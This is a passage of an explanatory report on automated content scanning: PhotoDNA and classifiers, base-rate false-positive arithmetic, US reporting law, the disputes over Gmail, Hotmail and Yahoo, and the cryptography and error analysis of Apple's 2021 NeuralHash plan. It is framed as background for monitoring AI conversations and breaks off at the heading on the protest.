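# Public objections to scanning user content, and what they imply for monitoring AI conversations

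## How companies scan what users write, send and store

Content scanning is the automated examination of what users write, send or store for particular kinds of content. The most familiar example is the spam filter, into which email providers began building machine learning in 2003, according to *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a report by fourteen computer security researchers. Companies now run similar checks on photos, videos, posts and private messages, looking for hate speech, terrorist propaganda, nudity where their rules forbid it, and images or videos of child sexual abuse, known as child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Most of the examples below involve CSAM because it has driven much of the technology and many of the public disputes.

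### From upload to report

Suppose a user attaches a photo to an email. The provider's server has to receive the message to deliver it, and software on that server checks the photo. The software either checks whether the photo matches something on a list or scores how strongly it resembles the kind of content the company wants to find. If there is no match, or the score is below the company's cut-off, the provider delivers the email and the user never hears about the check. Otherwise the software flags the photo, and in most systems a person then looks at it. Companies use this human review because the software makes mistakes. If the reviewer agrees with the software, the company may block the photo, warn the user, close the account or report the user to the authorities. If the check was for signs of suicide risk, the company may send the user a helpline number.

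Only software handles a photo until it goes to human review, when a stranger sees it. Supporters of scanning put a lot of weight on this difference. ECLAG, a coalition of child-protection groups, claimed that detection technology "doesn't 'read' messages" but only compares fingerprints or flags suspect items for people to verify. EDRi (2023), a European network of digital rights groups, reprinted that claim in order to dispute it. Opponents focus on the software's mistakes. In the *Joint statement of scientists and researchers* (2023), several hundred academics opposed an EU scanning proposal and said they expected many of the wrongly flagged items to be intimate pictures that consenting adults had legally sent each other. The harm to those people happens when a reviewer sees the pictures.

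### Fingerprints and classifiers

Hash matching, one of two kinds of check, compares a short fingerprint of a file, called a hash, with the hashes of known illegal files. Companies use perceptual hashes, which are the same or nearly the same for pictures that look alike, because an ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely if someone alters a single pixel.

The best known is PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed in 2009. In Microsoft's outline of the method, the software turns the picture into greyscale, lays a grid over it and gives each tiny square a numerical value, and these numbers together form the hash. The software then measures how far this hash is from each hash on the list and counts anything closer than a set threshold as a match. A looser threshold catches more cropped or recompressed copies, but also more unrelated pictures. *Breaking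 Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, by Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, lists Gmail, Facebook, Reddit and Discord among the services that use PhotoDNA.

A company that matches hashes needs only a list of hashes, so it does not have to keep the illegal pictures themselves, which would be a crime in many countries. In the United States the list comes from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearing house. NCMEC's analysts look at an image or video at least three times before adding its hash, and by the end of 2025 NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

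Hash matching finds only copies of pictures already on a list, so it misses new photos and newly typed sentences. For these, companies use a classifier, a model trained on examples of both target and innocent material to judge whether new content belongs to a category such as threats or grooming (an adult's attempts to win a child's trust for sexual purposes). Abelson and colleagues say classifiers are usually the best way to filter text. Nearly everything people type to a chatbot is new text, so checks on AI conversations rely mostly on classifiers and very little on hash matching.

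Classifiers are much less exact. In *Detecting sexually explicit content*, Gutfeter, Gajewska and Pacut (2024) built several systems to detect explicit images as one component of a CSAM detector. The best was 90.17% accurate, and only after they added neutral pictures and adult pornography to the training set. Classifiers make mistakes partly because the same picture can mean different things. A father photographed his infant son's inflamed penis because a nurse had asked for a picture, and Google's software flagged the photo, which would not have been on a fingerprint list (Anderson and Gilbert, 2022, *The Online Safety Bill*).

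### Who can read what

Either kind of check needs the content in readable form, so it matters a great deal who can read it. Most email, cloud storage and social media companies can read what passes through their computers, and they scan it there, which is called server-side scanning. This lets them keep their methods secret, use plenty of computing power, and compare millions of accounts at once, which is how spam filters learn from all users' complaints.

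End-to-end encryption prevents a company from scanning the content of messages on its servers, because only the sender and receiver can decrypt them. The company can still act on user complaints and on metadata, such as who wrote to whom and when.

Client-side scanning is a proposal for scanning content while still encrypting it. The software checks content on the user's own device, before the device encrypts or uploads it. Abelson and colleagues describe nearly the same steps as in server scanning, except that the company sends the list of hashes to every phone in a software update and the phone does the comparing. A match would probably trigger a second automated check on a server, then perhaps human review and a report to the police. Apple published the first concrete design in 2021, which would check photos on users' phones using its own hash, NeuralHash.

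| Arrangement | Where the check runs | Who can read an ordinary message | Who may learn of a flagged one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server-side scanning | The company's computers | Sender, receiver, company | Reviewers, possibly police |
| End-to-end encryption without scanning | Nowhere | Sender, receiver | Nobody, unless a user reports it |
| End-to-end encryption with client-side scanning | The user's device | Sender, receiver | Reviewers, possibly police |

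In theory, the method in the third row keeps the promise of the second for everyone who is innocent, but whether it does in practice has long been disputed. Reuter's *Wissenschaft schlägt wegen neuem Chatkontrolle-Vorschlag Alarm* reprinted a September 2024 letter in which 304 researchers likened the method to a government that never opens letters but installs cameras to watch over people's shoulders before they seal the envelope. In the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Claims by academic group calling for EU to abandon CSAM-blocking policies*, the IT director of a Canadian charity replied to the 2023 statement by comparing such a system to a smoke alarm, and pointed out that it would check only what leaves the device.

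Comparing scanning to a smoke alarm works as long as the scanner detects only what it was meant to detect. Abelson and colleagues argue that nothing technical guarantees this, because nobody can tell from a hash what picture it came from, so users cannot know whether the list on their phone was made from abuse images or political cartoons. Critics fear function creep, the extension of a scanning system to purposes beyond the one first announced. Levy and Robinson, two officials of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, think this problem is fairly easy to fix. In *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022), they propose that child-protection organisations around the world agree on one list and publish cryptographic proof of what it contains, and they see no reason why client-side scanning could not be safe in many situations. Their scheme would stop someone from secretly adding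 pictures to the list, but it would not stop a government from passing a law that adds a second list, which is the case critics worry about most.

### The base-rate calculation

The most common argument about scanning relies on arithmetic. If a service or a continent carries 10 billion messages a day and one in a million is illegal, there are 10,000 illegal messages a day. A scanner that catches 90% of them produces 9,000 true flags.

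If the scanner wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent messages, it produces about 10 million of these false positives every day, and only about one flag in 1,100 is correct. If a reviewer needed half a minute for each flag, checking them all would take some 83,000 hours a day, or more than 10,000 people working full shifts. With a false positive rate of one in a billion, the same scanner would produce about 10 false flags a day alongside the 9,000 true ones, and a few people could correct the mistakes.

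In symbols, if *b* is the share of messages that are illegal (the base rate), *c* the share of those that the scanner catches and *f* the false positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

*bc* / (*bc* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

When illegal content is rare, most flags are correct only if *f* is smaller than *bc*. In the example, that means fewer than about nine mistakes in ten million innocent messages, a far stricter standard than "99.9% accurate".

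One in a million is a realistic base rate for CSAM, at least on some services. Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items in 2024 and identified just over 26,000 as CSAM, or 2.7 per million, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025). The true share is probably somewhat higher because scanners miss some material.

The result therefore depends almost entirely on *f*, and each side cites a figure for it. Farid (2019) told the US Congress that PhotoDNA errs about once in 50 billion times. He contrasted this with a Facebook system that could tell broccoli from marijuana with 91% accuracy, which he thought hopeless at a billion uploads a day. *We support the draft Regulation to prevent and combat child sexual abuse* (2023), from the charity Terre des Hommes, repeats the PhotoDNA figure and adds that AI tools for new material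 have reached 99.9%. The charity meant this as reassurance, but if 99.9% means that the tools wrongly flag one innocent item in a thousand, that is the same rate that gave 10 million false flags above.

A second confusion is over which messages an error rate is a percentage of. Anderson and Gilbert report that the European Commission had internally accepted a false alarm rate of perhaps 10% for grooming detection, reasoning that a million grooming messages would bring a manageable 100,000 false alarms. They applied the same 10% to all 10 billion messages that Europeans send in a day and got a billion false alarms, or 625 a day for every police officer in the EU. The Commission left out the innocent messages, which are where false alarms come from. Anderson and Gilbert assumed that a company would run a classifier that flags one innocent message in ten, which no company would do, since it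 could raise the cut-off and accept more misses. I would not treat either figure as a forecast.

Companies report errors as a share of flagged items. At Google, reviewers rejected 10 of the 1,834 items that hash matching flagged in 2024, or 0.54%. At the social app Yubo, which uses classifiers to find new abuse images and grooming, moderators took no action on 13% of flags, down from 20% the year before. Both figures, collected by the European Commission, fit the general pattern that hash matching is seldom wrong, while classifiers are wrong often enough to need human review. Neither figure can be applied to a service with a different mix of users, because the share of wrong flags rises as illegal content gets rarer.

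The 50 billion figure deserves some caution too. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced it to Farid's testimony and found no explanation there of how he arrived at it. They then ran PhotoDNA on ordinary, unaltered pictures and found different-looking ones with nearly the same hash after roughly 25,000 to 130,000 images, depending on how close the hashes had to be. Because they compared the pictures with one another and not with a list of abuse images, their result can't replace the original error rate, but nobody independent has confirmed that rate.

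This arithmetic comes up in every dispute because the volumes are always huge and the illegal share tiny. Signatories of the 2023 statement predicted millions of errors a day from scanning the EU messages of a single app, and hundreds of millions of false positives once scanning covered billions of items a day. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's IT director asked what the single-app estimate was based on, and noted that people had made the same argument against PhotoDNA years earlier and that the "false positive apocalypse has never materialized". The Google figures support this point for hash matching. They provide little evidence about reading text for intent, and the Internet Society's *Rebuilding Trust* (2024) predicts that errors will increase at each step from known images to new images to grooming.

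### What US law requires

American companies report a great deal of CSAM, but no federal law requires them to look for it. The U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022) requires providers to report apparent CSAM offences "as soon as reasonably possible after obtaining actual knowledge" of them. PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2258A*, a summary of the current text, explains that the section does not require providers to monitor, scan or search. A large service that knowingly fails to report what it has found faces a fine of up to $850,000 for a first offence. Since 2024 the duty to report has also covered the online enticement of children and child sex trafficking.

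Reports go to NCMEC, which sorts them and passes them to the police. In 2025 it received 21.3 million, nearly all from companies, and 77% concerned uploads by users outside the United States. Just over 300 companies sent reports, and five of them sent more than three quarters. A company that never scans rarely learns of material it would have to report, so the counts partly reflect how much each company scans, and a low count doesn't show that a service is free of such material.

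The duty does not cover threats of violence or talk of suicide. If a company sends the police such a message unasked (a police referral), this section of the law did not require it to, and users can hold the company responsible for the choice. In the EU, lawmakers have argued since 2022 over detection orders, which would require a service to search for abuse material.

### What counts as backlash

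Backlash here means public objection with visible consequences for whoever does the scanning, such as a petition, a lawsuit, lost customers, a lost vote or a withdrawal. Private complaints and ordinary appeals do not count. Users in the EU appealed against Meta's decisions on about 254,500 items in 2023, and Meta restored around 11,600. Those appeals are some evidence about errors, but each came from a person who wanted an account or a photo back, and they had little effect on Meta beyond the work of handling them.

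Scanning that nobody notices leaves no record of protest. Microsoft reported no complaints from EU users in 2023 or 2024, while it processed more than 21 billion items worldwide. This should not be read as consent, because people whose messages pass a check seldom know there was one, and people whom it rightly catches have good reason to keep quiet. The recorded disputes are therefore an unusual sample, in which somebody found out about the scanning, disliked it and was able to impose consequences on the company or lawmakers.

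## Email and cloud scanning from 2004 to 2022

### Gmail's advertisements, 2004 to 2017

On 1 April 2004 Google began releasing Gmail, a free email service that gave each user a gigabyte of storage. Google announced that advertisers would pay for the service, that software would search every incoming message for keywords and place matching ads beside it, and that users could not opt out. Five days later 31 privacy and consumer organisations and advocates asked Google's founders to suspend Gmail, in a letter reproduced in full in Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Organizations Urge Google to Suspend Gmail* (2004).

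Google's main defence was that no person would read the mail. Software would scan it, as antivirus and spam filters already did, according to Search Engine Journal. The signatories objected that spam filters remove harmful content from a person's mail, whereas Google would be adding advertisers' content. They also thought a computer could be as invasive as a human listener, since it can store and connect far more information. But they worried less about the ads, which they called a "transient use" of the system, than about Google turning it to law enforcement "by choice or by court order". They pointed out that the FBI had already got a court to make a car navigation service monitor conversations in cars.

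People without Gmail accounts objected that Google would scan, without their agreement, whatever they sent to a Gmail address. The Washington Times (2004) gave this as part of the reason scanning alarmed critics more than anything else about the service. Google executive Nicole Wong told a conference of privacy advocates that the scanning was a necessary trade-off, saying, "To have free e-mail, you have to have ads" (Pallatto, *Google Defends Scanning E-Mail for Ad Links*, 2004).

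California state senator Liz Figueroa proposed SB 1822, which would have let providers scan incoming mail only if both sender and receiver consented. Even this version exempted scanning for spam and viruses, as Tech Monitor noted. Within weeks the bill had lost the consent rule and allowed scanning for ads. Google then dropped its opposition, and the state senate passed the bill 24 to 8, according to CRN's *Calif. Senate OKs E-Mail Scanning Limits*. The bill died in the Assembly that November. Complaints to regulators did no better at first. The British group Privacy International wrote to authorities in 16 countries, and three American groups asked California's attorney general whether Gmail broke the state's wiretapping law. He replied that he did not have enough information to tell, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Google's New Email Service, Gmail, Under Fire for Privacy Concerns*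 (2004).

The wiretapping argument returned in a series of lawsuits beginning in November 2010. The federal Wiretap Act forbids intercepting other people's communications but exempts what a provider does in the ordinary course of its business, and Google argued that scanning for ads was part of its business. In *In re Google Inc. Gmail Litigation* (2013), Judge Lucy Koh of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California read the exception much more narrowly, as covering only interceptions that helped a provider deliver email or were incidental to delivering it. The plaintiffs alleged that Gmail scanned for ads on separate equipment from its spam filter and could run without scanning for ads, which was enough for Koh to let the case proceed. Google warned that such a narrow reading would make spam control impossible. Koh disagreed, reasoning that some spam-control features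 might well count as necessary to the service and that a provider could ask for consent to the rest.

The case then failed over consent. In March 2014 Koh refused to let the plaintiffs sue as a class because whether each person had agreed to the scanning was a separate question, as the law firm ZwillGen explained in *Court Denies Plaintiffs' Motion for Class Certification* (2014). A later class action on behalf of people who did not use Gmail ended in a settlement. Koh rejected the first settlement, JURIST reported in *Federal judge rejects Google e-mail scanning settlement* (2017), but in February 2018 the court approved one worth $2.2 million, according to *Google Message Scanning*, a page by the plaintiffs' lawyers, Lieff Cabraser.

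In February 2013, Microsoft used the issue to advertise its own email service, Outlook.com, under the slogan "Don't get Scroogled". Microsoft's *Don't Get Scroogled by Gmail* (2013) cited a poll the company had commissioned, in which 70% of consumers did not know that big email providers scanned mail to sell ads and 88% disapproved once they were told. Microsoft described the practice as "reading through" people's personal email, and if the pollsters used similar words, 88% is probably too high. Mitchell (2013) pointed out in *Much like Google, Microsoft also scans your email* that Microsoft scanned its own users' mail too, though to block spam.

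Microsoft also ran a petition. About 0.002% of Gmail's users, or one in 50,000, signed it, according to MarTech's *Microsoft's "Scroogled" Campaign Against Gmail Wins 0.002% Of Users*, and some signers threatened to leave but didn't. A follow-up, MarTech's *The Rise & Fall Of Microsoft's "Scroogled" Petition Against Gmail*, found no sign that the campaign had slowed Gmail's growth. The poll and petition figures are compatible, because disapproving in a poll takes no effort and changing an email address is a nuisance. But Google had much more reason to care about the petition figure.

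Google stopped scanning consumer mail for ads in 2017, thirteen years after the letter. By then Gmail had more than 1.2 billion users. Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, said in *As G Suite gains traction in the enterprise* (2017) that the change would bring free Gmail into line with the paid business version, which had never used mail to target ads. SiliconANGLE (2017) reported that business customers had often confused the two. The lawsuit over non-users' mail was still open and may have played a part, but the stated reason was commercial. Google kept scanning for spam, hacking and phishing, and Greene advertised this as a strength.

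### Hotmail and Yahoo

Microsoft's campaign looked awkward a year later, when news outlets reported on 20 March 2014 that the company's investigators had gone into a blogger's Hotmail account in 2012. They suspected an employee of passing him stolen Microsoft code, including code connected with product activation. Unlike automated scanning, this involved people reading one person's mail, but it raised the same question of what a provider may do with mail it can read. Microsoft had not broken its own rules, because its user agreement let it look at the content of communications "to protect the rights or property of Microsoft", according to a Guardian report reprinted in Transcend's *Microsoft Tightens Privacy Policy after Admitting to Reading Journalist's Emails*.

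Microsoft's deputy general counsel, Frank, first defended the search as an extraordinary step and promised stronger policies in *Microsoft clarifies/revises procedures for searching Hotmail accounts*. Critics found this very weak because, as Techdirt's *Kudos* complained, Microsoft could still search accounts on its own judgement. On 28 March, eight days after the first reports, the general counsel, Brad Smith, announced that Microsoft would no longer inspect customers' private content when it suspected theft of its property. It would refer such cases to the police and write this into its terms of service, he said in a post that the privacy blogger Dissent (2014) reprinted in *We're listening*. According to Microsoft (2014), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had criticised the search, gave the company its top rating on government data requests that May.

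In this dispute, referring the case to the police was the remedy. People objected to a company investigating and judging a case in which it was the victim, and referral put an outsider in charge.

Reuters' *Yahoo Has Reportedly Been Spying on Hundreds of Millions of Its Mail* (October 2016) reported that Yahoo had built software in 2015 to search all its customers' incoming email for a set of characters supplied by US intelligence officials. The chief executive, Marissa Mayer, had decided not to fight the classified government order, partly because she and other executives expected to lose. She had asked the email engineers to write the program without telling the company's security team, which found it within weeks and thought that hackers had broken in. The security chief, Alex Stamos, resigned and told his staff that a flaw in the program could have let hackers read the stored messages.

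Officials told reporters that Yahoo had only adapted a filter it already used for spam and child abuse images, according to Stanford Law School's summary of a New York Times report. If so, this was almost exactly the function creep that the signatories of the Gmail letter had predicted eleven years before the order, but it happened to a kind of scanning they had not objected to. Former employees disputed this in Reuters' *U.S. Pressed to Disclose Secret Court's Order on Yahoo Email Search* (2016). They said that the abuse filters could not search text, that many staff could see the spam filters, and that the new program sat deep in the servers' operating system, where it was hard to detect. If they were right, Yahoo's conduct was worse, but the case is weaker evidence that existing filters get repurposed, since the government needed something new.

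Yahoo called the report "misleading", according to *Yahoo denies surveillance claims amid privacy outcry* (2016). The American Civil Liberties Union said, in a news report posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, that customers relied on technology companies to challenge such orders. Senator Ron Wyden called for the government to publish the legal reasoning. Google told reporters that its answer to any such request would be "no way", according to Tom's Guide's *Yahoo Spied On User Emails for US Government*. In Reuters' *Yahoo Email Scanning For U.S. Spy Agency Shows Push to Recast Privacy* (2016), Robert Litt, the intelligence agencies' chief lawyer, offered the most direct defence. He compared computerised scanning of messages to a provider's virus check and thought that neither should count as a search requiring a warrant. His argument resembles Google's in 2004 that scanning by a machine matters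 less than reading by a person.

Yahoo's security chief left over the decision, but the wider harm to the company is hard to measure. The news broke while Yahoo was trying to sell its main business, weeks after it had disclosed the theft of data from 500 million accounts, so any damage to its reputation had more than one cause.

### Scanning that drew little protest

Throughout this period, the same companies also checked the same mail for spam, malware and known abuse images. Hardly anyone objected to the spam and malware checks. Figueroa's bill, the Gmail letter and Judge Koh's ruling all treated spam filtering as separate and more acceptable.

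Scanning for known abuse images drew public attention in the summer of 2014, when Houston police arrested John Henry Skillern, a 41-year-old restaurant worker. Google's software had detected explicit images of a young girl in an email he was sending to a friend, and Google had reported him to NCMEC, as the law required. Skillern had a 1994 conviction for sexually assaulting an eight-year-old boy, according to CBS News' *Tip from Google leads to Texas child porn arrest*. A detective praised Google, telling reporters that he could not see inside Skillern's email, "but Google can".

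The case raised some privacy concerns (Scripps News, *Google's Gmail Tip Leads To Child Porn Arrest Near Houston*), and Google defended its policy (Macpherson, 2014, *Google defends child porn tip-offs to police*). But nothing like the 2004 campaign followed. The case was about as favourable to scanning as possible, because the suspect had a previous conviction and nobody publicly doubted that the match was correct. It shows that people will put up with scanning that works, but it is little evidence of how they would react to a mistake. The mistakes that became public came later, from a different tool.

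### The medical photos

In 2018 Google introduced a classifier that could recognise abuse images that were not on any list. It flagged the father in Anderson and Gilbert's example, whom the New York Times' *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022) calls Mark. In February 2021 he photographed his son's swollen genitals, and his wife sent some of the pictures to their health care provider. Mark's phone also backed up his photos to Google's cloud. Google says it scans only after an "affirmative action" by the user, but it counts an automatic backup as one.

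Two days later Google disabled his account. He lost more than a decade of emails, contacts and photos. Google was also his phone company, so he lost his phone number too, and without it he could not receive the security codes for his other accounts. The police got a search warrant for everything Google held on him, including his location history and internet searches. The investigator concluded that "no crime occurred", but couldn't reach Mark because Mark's phone number and email address no longer worked. Mark appealed to Google again with the police report, and Google refused again.

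A second father, Cassio in Houston, went through the same thing a day after Mark. He had taken his pictures at a paediatrician's request. A detective quickly cleared him after he showed his messages with the doctor, but he did not get his account back either.

Human review did not catch either mistake, and Google stood by both decisions. A Google moderator would have looked at the flagged photos and agreed with the software, and the reporter, who saw Mark's pictures, thought the decision to flag them was understandable. The reviewers had only the images, without the messages that explained them to the police. Google's head of child safety, Claire Lilley, said reviewers had seen no rash or redness, and that a further search of Mark's account had found a video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark did not remember the video but supposed he had filmed his wife and son one morning.

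Critics objected mostly that users had no way to get their accounts back. Google disabled more than 270,000 accounts under its child abuse rules in 2021. If it was wrong about only one in a thousand, about 270 people would have wrongly lost their accounts that year, as Mark did. By the end of 2022 Google had changed its appeals process, according to *Google Changes Appeals Process for Suspected Child Abuse Images* (2023), which quotes a further New York Times report. Google now promises to review up to two appeals and to restore the account if one succeeds.

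There is a serious argument for Google's strictness. Dave Willner, a former trust and safety manager, told The New York Times, in a story that NZ Herald republished, that paedophiles collect and share innocent family pictures. A harmless origin therefore does not prove that an upload is harmless. But a correct match does not prove that the user did anything wrong either. The developer Mark Russo had done nothing wrong, but he lost his Google accounts for months because a widely used AI dataset he had uploaded contained real abuse images, as 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* reported.

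### Matches that no person has checked

Mark's pictures were new, so a person at Google looked at them. With hash matching, a company can skip this review because an employee has already seen another copy of the picture. American courts have disagreed on whether the police may then open the file without a warrant.

The leading case began in June 2015, when Google's software matched four of Luke Wilson's email attachments to images that its staff had earlier judged to be child pornography. Google automatically reported him to NCMEC, which passed the files to a police task force in San Diego. Nobody at Google or NCMEC had opened them. An agent opened the files without a warrant, described what he saw to obtain warrants for Wilson's email and home, and found thousands more images. A court sentenced Wilson to 11 years.

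The US Constitution's Fourth Amendment restricts only government searches, so Google needed no warrant. Under the private search doctrine, the police may also repeat a private party's search without a warrant, provided they go no further. In *United States v. Wilson*, Judge Berzon (2021) held for a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, that the agent had gone further in two ways. He learned what the pictures showed, when Google had passed on only a category label, and he looked at files that no one at Google had looked at. Prosecutors also had not shown that the files were exact duplicates of ones Google's staff had seen. The court added that even if they were, an employee's viewing of someone else's copy did not take away Wilson's own right to privacy. It threw out the conviction. A California state court had already accepted the same search of the same four images.

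Google and Litt had played down automated scanning by arguing that only viewing by a human matters. Here the same idea helped the user, because Berzon took it to mean that Wilson's files were still private until the agent opened them.

The ruling did not affect Google's right to scan, and it placed little burden on the police. The San Diego task force now gets a warrant before it opens files that no provider has viewed. A match is probably enough to obtain one, as the Second Circuit observed when it took a similar view in *United States v. Maher*. The Fourth Circuit agreed in March 2026, reasoning that a user who knows Google might look does not thereby expect the government to, according to *Fourth Circuit Holds Cloud File Search Needs Warrant, Widening Circuit Split* (2026). The Fifth and Sixth Circuits had ruled the other way, and the Eleventh joined them in July 2026, according to *CA11*,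 a legal blog's note on that decision.

### What separated tolerated from resisted scanning

| Scanning or search | Who stood to gain | What users could know | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam and malware filters | The user | Common knowledge | Almost none |
| Known abuse images | Abused children | Public policy, seldom noticed | Some concern in 2014 |
| Gmail ads | Google and advertisers | Announced at launch | Letters, a failed bill, lawsuits; ended after 13 years |
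| Hotmail account | Microsoft | Allowed by the terms, done in secret | Policy change in eight days |
| Yahoo search | US intelligence | Secret by court order | Outcry, a resignation, calls to publish the order |
| New abuse images | Abused children | Public policy, seldom noticed | Criticism of errors; changed appeals |

Who benefits from the scanning is the factor that best fits the table. Users accepted checks that benefited them, but people speaking on their behalf objected when the company or the state benefited instead. Scanning for abuse images is a partial exception, since the person whose mail Google scans gains nothing. But most people would expect never to hear from that scanner, and it is difficult to campaign against finding abused children. After Mark's case, anyone with a small child and a phone could no longer assume the scanner would never flag them.

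The effect of secrecy is less clear. Google was open about its ads and met the longest resistance of all, so disclosure alone does not guarantee acceptance. A clause in the terms of service did not protect Microsoft either. Secrecy seems to make the reaction stronger once it ends, because people then object to the concealment as well as the search.

How quickly a company gave in to objections may have depended mostly on what it had to lose. Microsoft lost almost nothing by giving up a power that it said it had used in extraordinary circumstances. Google was defending the way it paid for Gmail, and it kept scanning emails until its business customers gave it a reason to stop.

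These are guesses from six cases, all involving large American companies. Most of the objectors were organised groups, politicians, lawyers and journalists, while ordinary users mostly kept using the services. No two cases differ in only one respect. The closest to a controlled comparison is between Gmail's ads and its spam filter, since the same company scanned the same messages at the same time for both. But the two differed in both purpose and beneficiary, so we can't tell which difference mattered to people.

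## Apple's plan to check photos on users' phones, from 2021

The scanners described so far ran on company computers and checked content that users had already sent there. On 5 August 2021, Apple announced a check that would begin on the phone. Software on iPhones in the United States would compare photos with known CSAM just before uploading them to iCloud Photos, Apple's online photo library. Google already checked uploads on its servers. Apple could have done the same, because it could read its customers' iCloud photos at the time, but it designed a system meant to learn as little as possible about them. Apple postponed the plan within a month and abandoned it in December 2022.

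### How the check would have worked

Apple planned to build its list of hashes from those supplied by NCMEC and at least one child-safety organisation under a different government, keeping only hashes that both had supplied. Apple (2021) explained in a security review, published about a week after the announcement, that this would stop a single government from adding other pictures to the list by pressuring its own organisation. Apple would then scramble each hash with a secret number ("blinding" it) and include the same blinded list in every copy of the operating system worldwide. It would also publish a fingerprint of the whole list so that users could check that their phone had the same list as everyone else's.

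Before uploading a photo, a user's phone would compute the photo's NeuralHash, which stays the same if someone slightly crops or resizes the picture or turns it black and white. Unlike matching with PhotoDNA, matching with NeuralHash requires two hashes to be exactly equal. This suits cryptography, because it is much easier to test in secret whether two numbers are equal than whether they are nearly equal.

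The phone would compare the hashes by private set intersection, a method that lets two parties find what their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. Stripped to its core, it works like this:

1. Apple picks a secret number *a* and stores each hash *h* on the list as *h*<sup>*a*</sup>, using a kind of arithmetic in which nobody can work backwards to *a* or *h*.
2. The phone takes the photo's hash *p*, which determines the list entry to compare it with. It picks a random number *r*, raises the entry to the power *r*, and uses the result, *h*<sup>*ar*</sup>, as a key to encrypt a small file about the photo.
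3. The phone sends Apple the encrypted file and *p*<sup>*r*</sup>.
4. Apple raises *p*<sup>*r*</sup> to the power *a*, which gives *p*<sup>*ar*</sup>. If *p* and *h* are equal, this is the key. If they differ, it opens nothing.

For each photo it checks, the phone makes a small file that Apple called a safety voucher, which contains the photo's NeuralHash and a low-resolution copy. The phone does the same work whether or not the photo matches, so nobody can find out from the phone which photos matched.

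A single match would still not have shown Apple the copy, because the voucher had a second layer of encryption, and Apple would have needed many matches to reconstruct its key. The method is called threshold secret sharing. Suppose the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each share is one point on the line. One point doesn't reveal the secret, since lines of every slope pass through it, but two points determine the line. A curve of degree 29 works the same way but takes 30 points, and any fewer reveal nothing about the secret. Each account would have had its own secret, and each matching photo would have given Apple one more point. Decentralized Thoughts' *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (2021) identifies this threshold as the new element in Apple's version of private set intersection.

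Apple did not want to know even that an account had a few matches, so the phone would replace some real vouchers with dummy ones full of noise. Apple's servers would not be able to tell the two apart until an account passed the threshold.

Once an account had 30 matches, Apple could open only the vouchers of the matching photos. Its servers would check the low-resolution copies with a different hash, and then an employee would look at them. If the employee agreed that they showed child abuse, Apple would disable the account and report the user to NCMEC. Users could appeal, according to Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021). The check covered only photos on their way to iCloud Photos, so users could avoid it by switching that service off.

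### One in a trillion

Apple said that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would be less than one in a trillion. In Apple's tests, NeuralHash produced three false matches on 100 million photos that were not CSAM and none on about 500,000 pornographic pictures of adults. To be safe, Apple assumed one false match per million photos in real use and set the threshold accordingly. It called this a margin of two orders of magnitude, though the assumed rate is about 33 times the rate in the first test.

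The sum is easy to reproduce. If a library has *N* photos and each has a chance *q* of a false match, the expected number of false matches is *λ* = *Nq*. If the errors are independent of one another, the number of false matches follows a Poisson distribution almost exactly, and the chance of at least 30 is

*P* = Σ<sub>*k* ≥ 30</sub> e<sup>−*λ*</sup> *λ*<sup>*k*</sup> / *k*!

Apple assumed that every library was larger than the largest real one, but its review doesn't give the size. If we assume a huge library of 5 million photos and one error per million, *λ* is 5. The first term of the sum, for exactly 30 false matches, is about 2.4 × 10<sup>−14</sup>, and the later terms bring the total to 2.8 × 10<sup>−14</sup>. That is about 35 times lower than the limit Apple promised. With a threshold of 28, the probability would have been only just below that limit.

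The threshold deals with the base-rate problem that defeats many scanning proposals. Without it, an account with 10,000 photos would have a 1% chance of at least one false match, so about 10 million of a billion such accounts would have one. The threshold would lower the chance of a wrong flag to one in a trillion per account, or an expected 0.001 wrong flags across a billion accounts. But the system would never have alerted Apple to a user with 29 known abuse images, or to one with any number of new ones.

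All this depends on the errors being independent, and there is good reason to doubt that. NeuralHash is designed to give similar pictures the same hash. People take photos in bursts, so if one picture of a beach matches by mistake, the next 49 pictures of the same beach may match too. The table shows the extreme case, where photos come in bursts of 50 that match or fail to match together.

| Library | Assumed error rate | Expected false matches | Chance of 30 or more |
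|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million photos, independent errors | 3 in 100 million (measured) | 0.15 | about 6 in 10<sup>58</sup> |
| 5 million photos, independent errors | 1 in a million (Apple's assumption) | 5 | about 3 in 10<sup>14</sup> |
| 5 million photos, independent errors | 1 in 100,000 | 50 | more than 99% |
| 5 million photos in bursts of 50 | 1 in a million | 5 | about 1 in 10 |
| 10,000 photos in bursts of 50 | 1 in a million | 0.01 | about 1 in 5,000 |

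The bursts raise the chance of a false flag by a factor of trillions without changing the expected number of false matches. Real bursts are shorter and vary more, so one in 5,000 is far too high an estimate for an ordinary user. But nobody can show that the chance is as low as one in a trillion without data on how errors cluster, which Apple did not publish.

Open Privacy's *ftpsi parameters* raises a related problem. Outsiders know nothing about the 100 million test photos, and NeuralHash may handle some kinds of image less well than others. Someone whose photos were mostly of those kinds would have a higher error rate than average. The pornography test was too small to settle this. It found no errors in 500,000 pictures, but the true rate could still be as high as about six in a million, which is worse than the worst case Apple assumed. This gap alone would have done little harm, since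 a user with 100,000 such pictures would still expect less than one false match.

The formula also doesn't cover errors that someone causes deliberately. An attacker who can make innocent-looking pictures that match the list could reach the threshold by getting 30 of them into a victim's library.

In both cases Apple would have relied on the second hash and the employee. Google's reviewers had failed to catch the mistaken flags on the two fathers, but those really were photos of naked children, and a reviewer would much more easily see that 50 pictures of a beach had been flagged by mistake. So if the arithmetic was wrong, the likely harm was that a stranger would see somebody's private photos, and a false police report was much less likely.

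### The protest

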